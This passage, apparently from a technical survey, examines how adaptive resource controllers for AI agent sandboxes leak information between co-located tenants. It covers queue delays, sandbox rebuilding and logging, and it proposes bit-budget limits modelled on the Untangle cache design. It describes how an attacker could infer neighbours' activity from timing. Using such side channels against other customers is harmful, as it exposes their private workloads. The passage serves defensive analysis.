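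Li and colleagues tested an adapted version of that controller on busy hosts. Only 52% to 84% of the longer tool calls finished within 10% of their normal time, so contention remained easy to detect. Their own system did better by delaying tool calls until the host had room, which should also reveal less to a neighbour that times its own work. But the length of the delay depends on what other customers are running. Shell commands wait in the queue while simple file reads skip it, so an attacker could compare their delays to estimate how busy the host was.

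*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing waiting sandboxes from memory when the host runs short, then rebuilding them for the next tool call. A customer whose sandbox came back slowly could infer that its neighbours were using a lot of memory. The rebuilding would also show anyone watching the host's disk when a tool call starts.

None of these researchers measured what an observer in one sandbox could learn about another. They tested speed, memory use and failures, so it is unknown whether adaptive control increases or reduces the leak overall. An operator could find out by running the same leakage test with the controller on and off.

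These systems also create detailed records. Li and colleagues' software measures every sandbox four times a second, and its proxy records every model request and response. The threat catalogue *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists performance-optimisation logs as a side channel and warns that central logs can expose many agents at once.

### Limiting what adaptation reveals

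Research on processor caches offers a way to limit the leak while still adapting resources to demand. *Untangle* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) studies caches whose partitions grow and shrink with each program's needs. In a simulated eight-core processor, four mixes of programs ran 11% to 14% faster with resizing than with fixed partitions. But each change of size can reveal something about the program that caused it. With nine possible sizes, the usual worst-case estimate of the leak is $\log_2 9\approx 3.2$ bits per resizing decision.

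The design separates the choice of a cache partition's size from the timing of the change. It considers a change after a program has completed a set number of instructions, rather than after a set time, and ignores cache use that the programmer has marked as secret. The size then no longer depends on how fast the program runs. The timing of the change can still leak information, so the system adds a random delay. On average, the design reduced the leak per decision by 78% at about the same speed. Users can also limit the total leak to a set number of bits. Once a program reaches that limit, its partition stops changing and reveals nothing more, though this may slow the program down.

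Marking secrets suits an encryption key better than an agent, whose whole pattern of activity may be sensitive. The total limit would be easier to adopt. Hong's controller chooses among three levels of protection ten times a second, so the same worst-case estimate gives

$$10\times\log_2 3\approx 16 \text{ bits per second.}$$

This greatly overstates the real leak, since tool calls and waits often last for seconds, but it shows how little the design itself guarantees. A controller that chose one of three levels once a minute, at fixed times, would reveal at most 16 bits in a ten-minute run. Since memory bursts last only a second or two, the controller would have to hold the extra memory for the whole minute in which it expected a burst.
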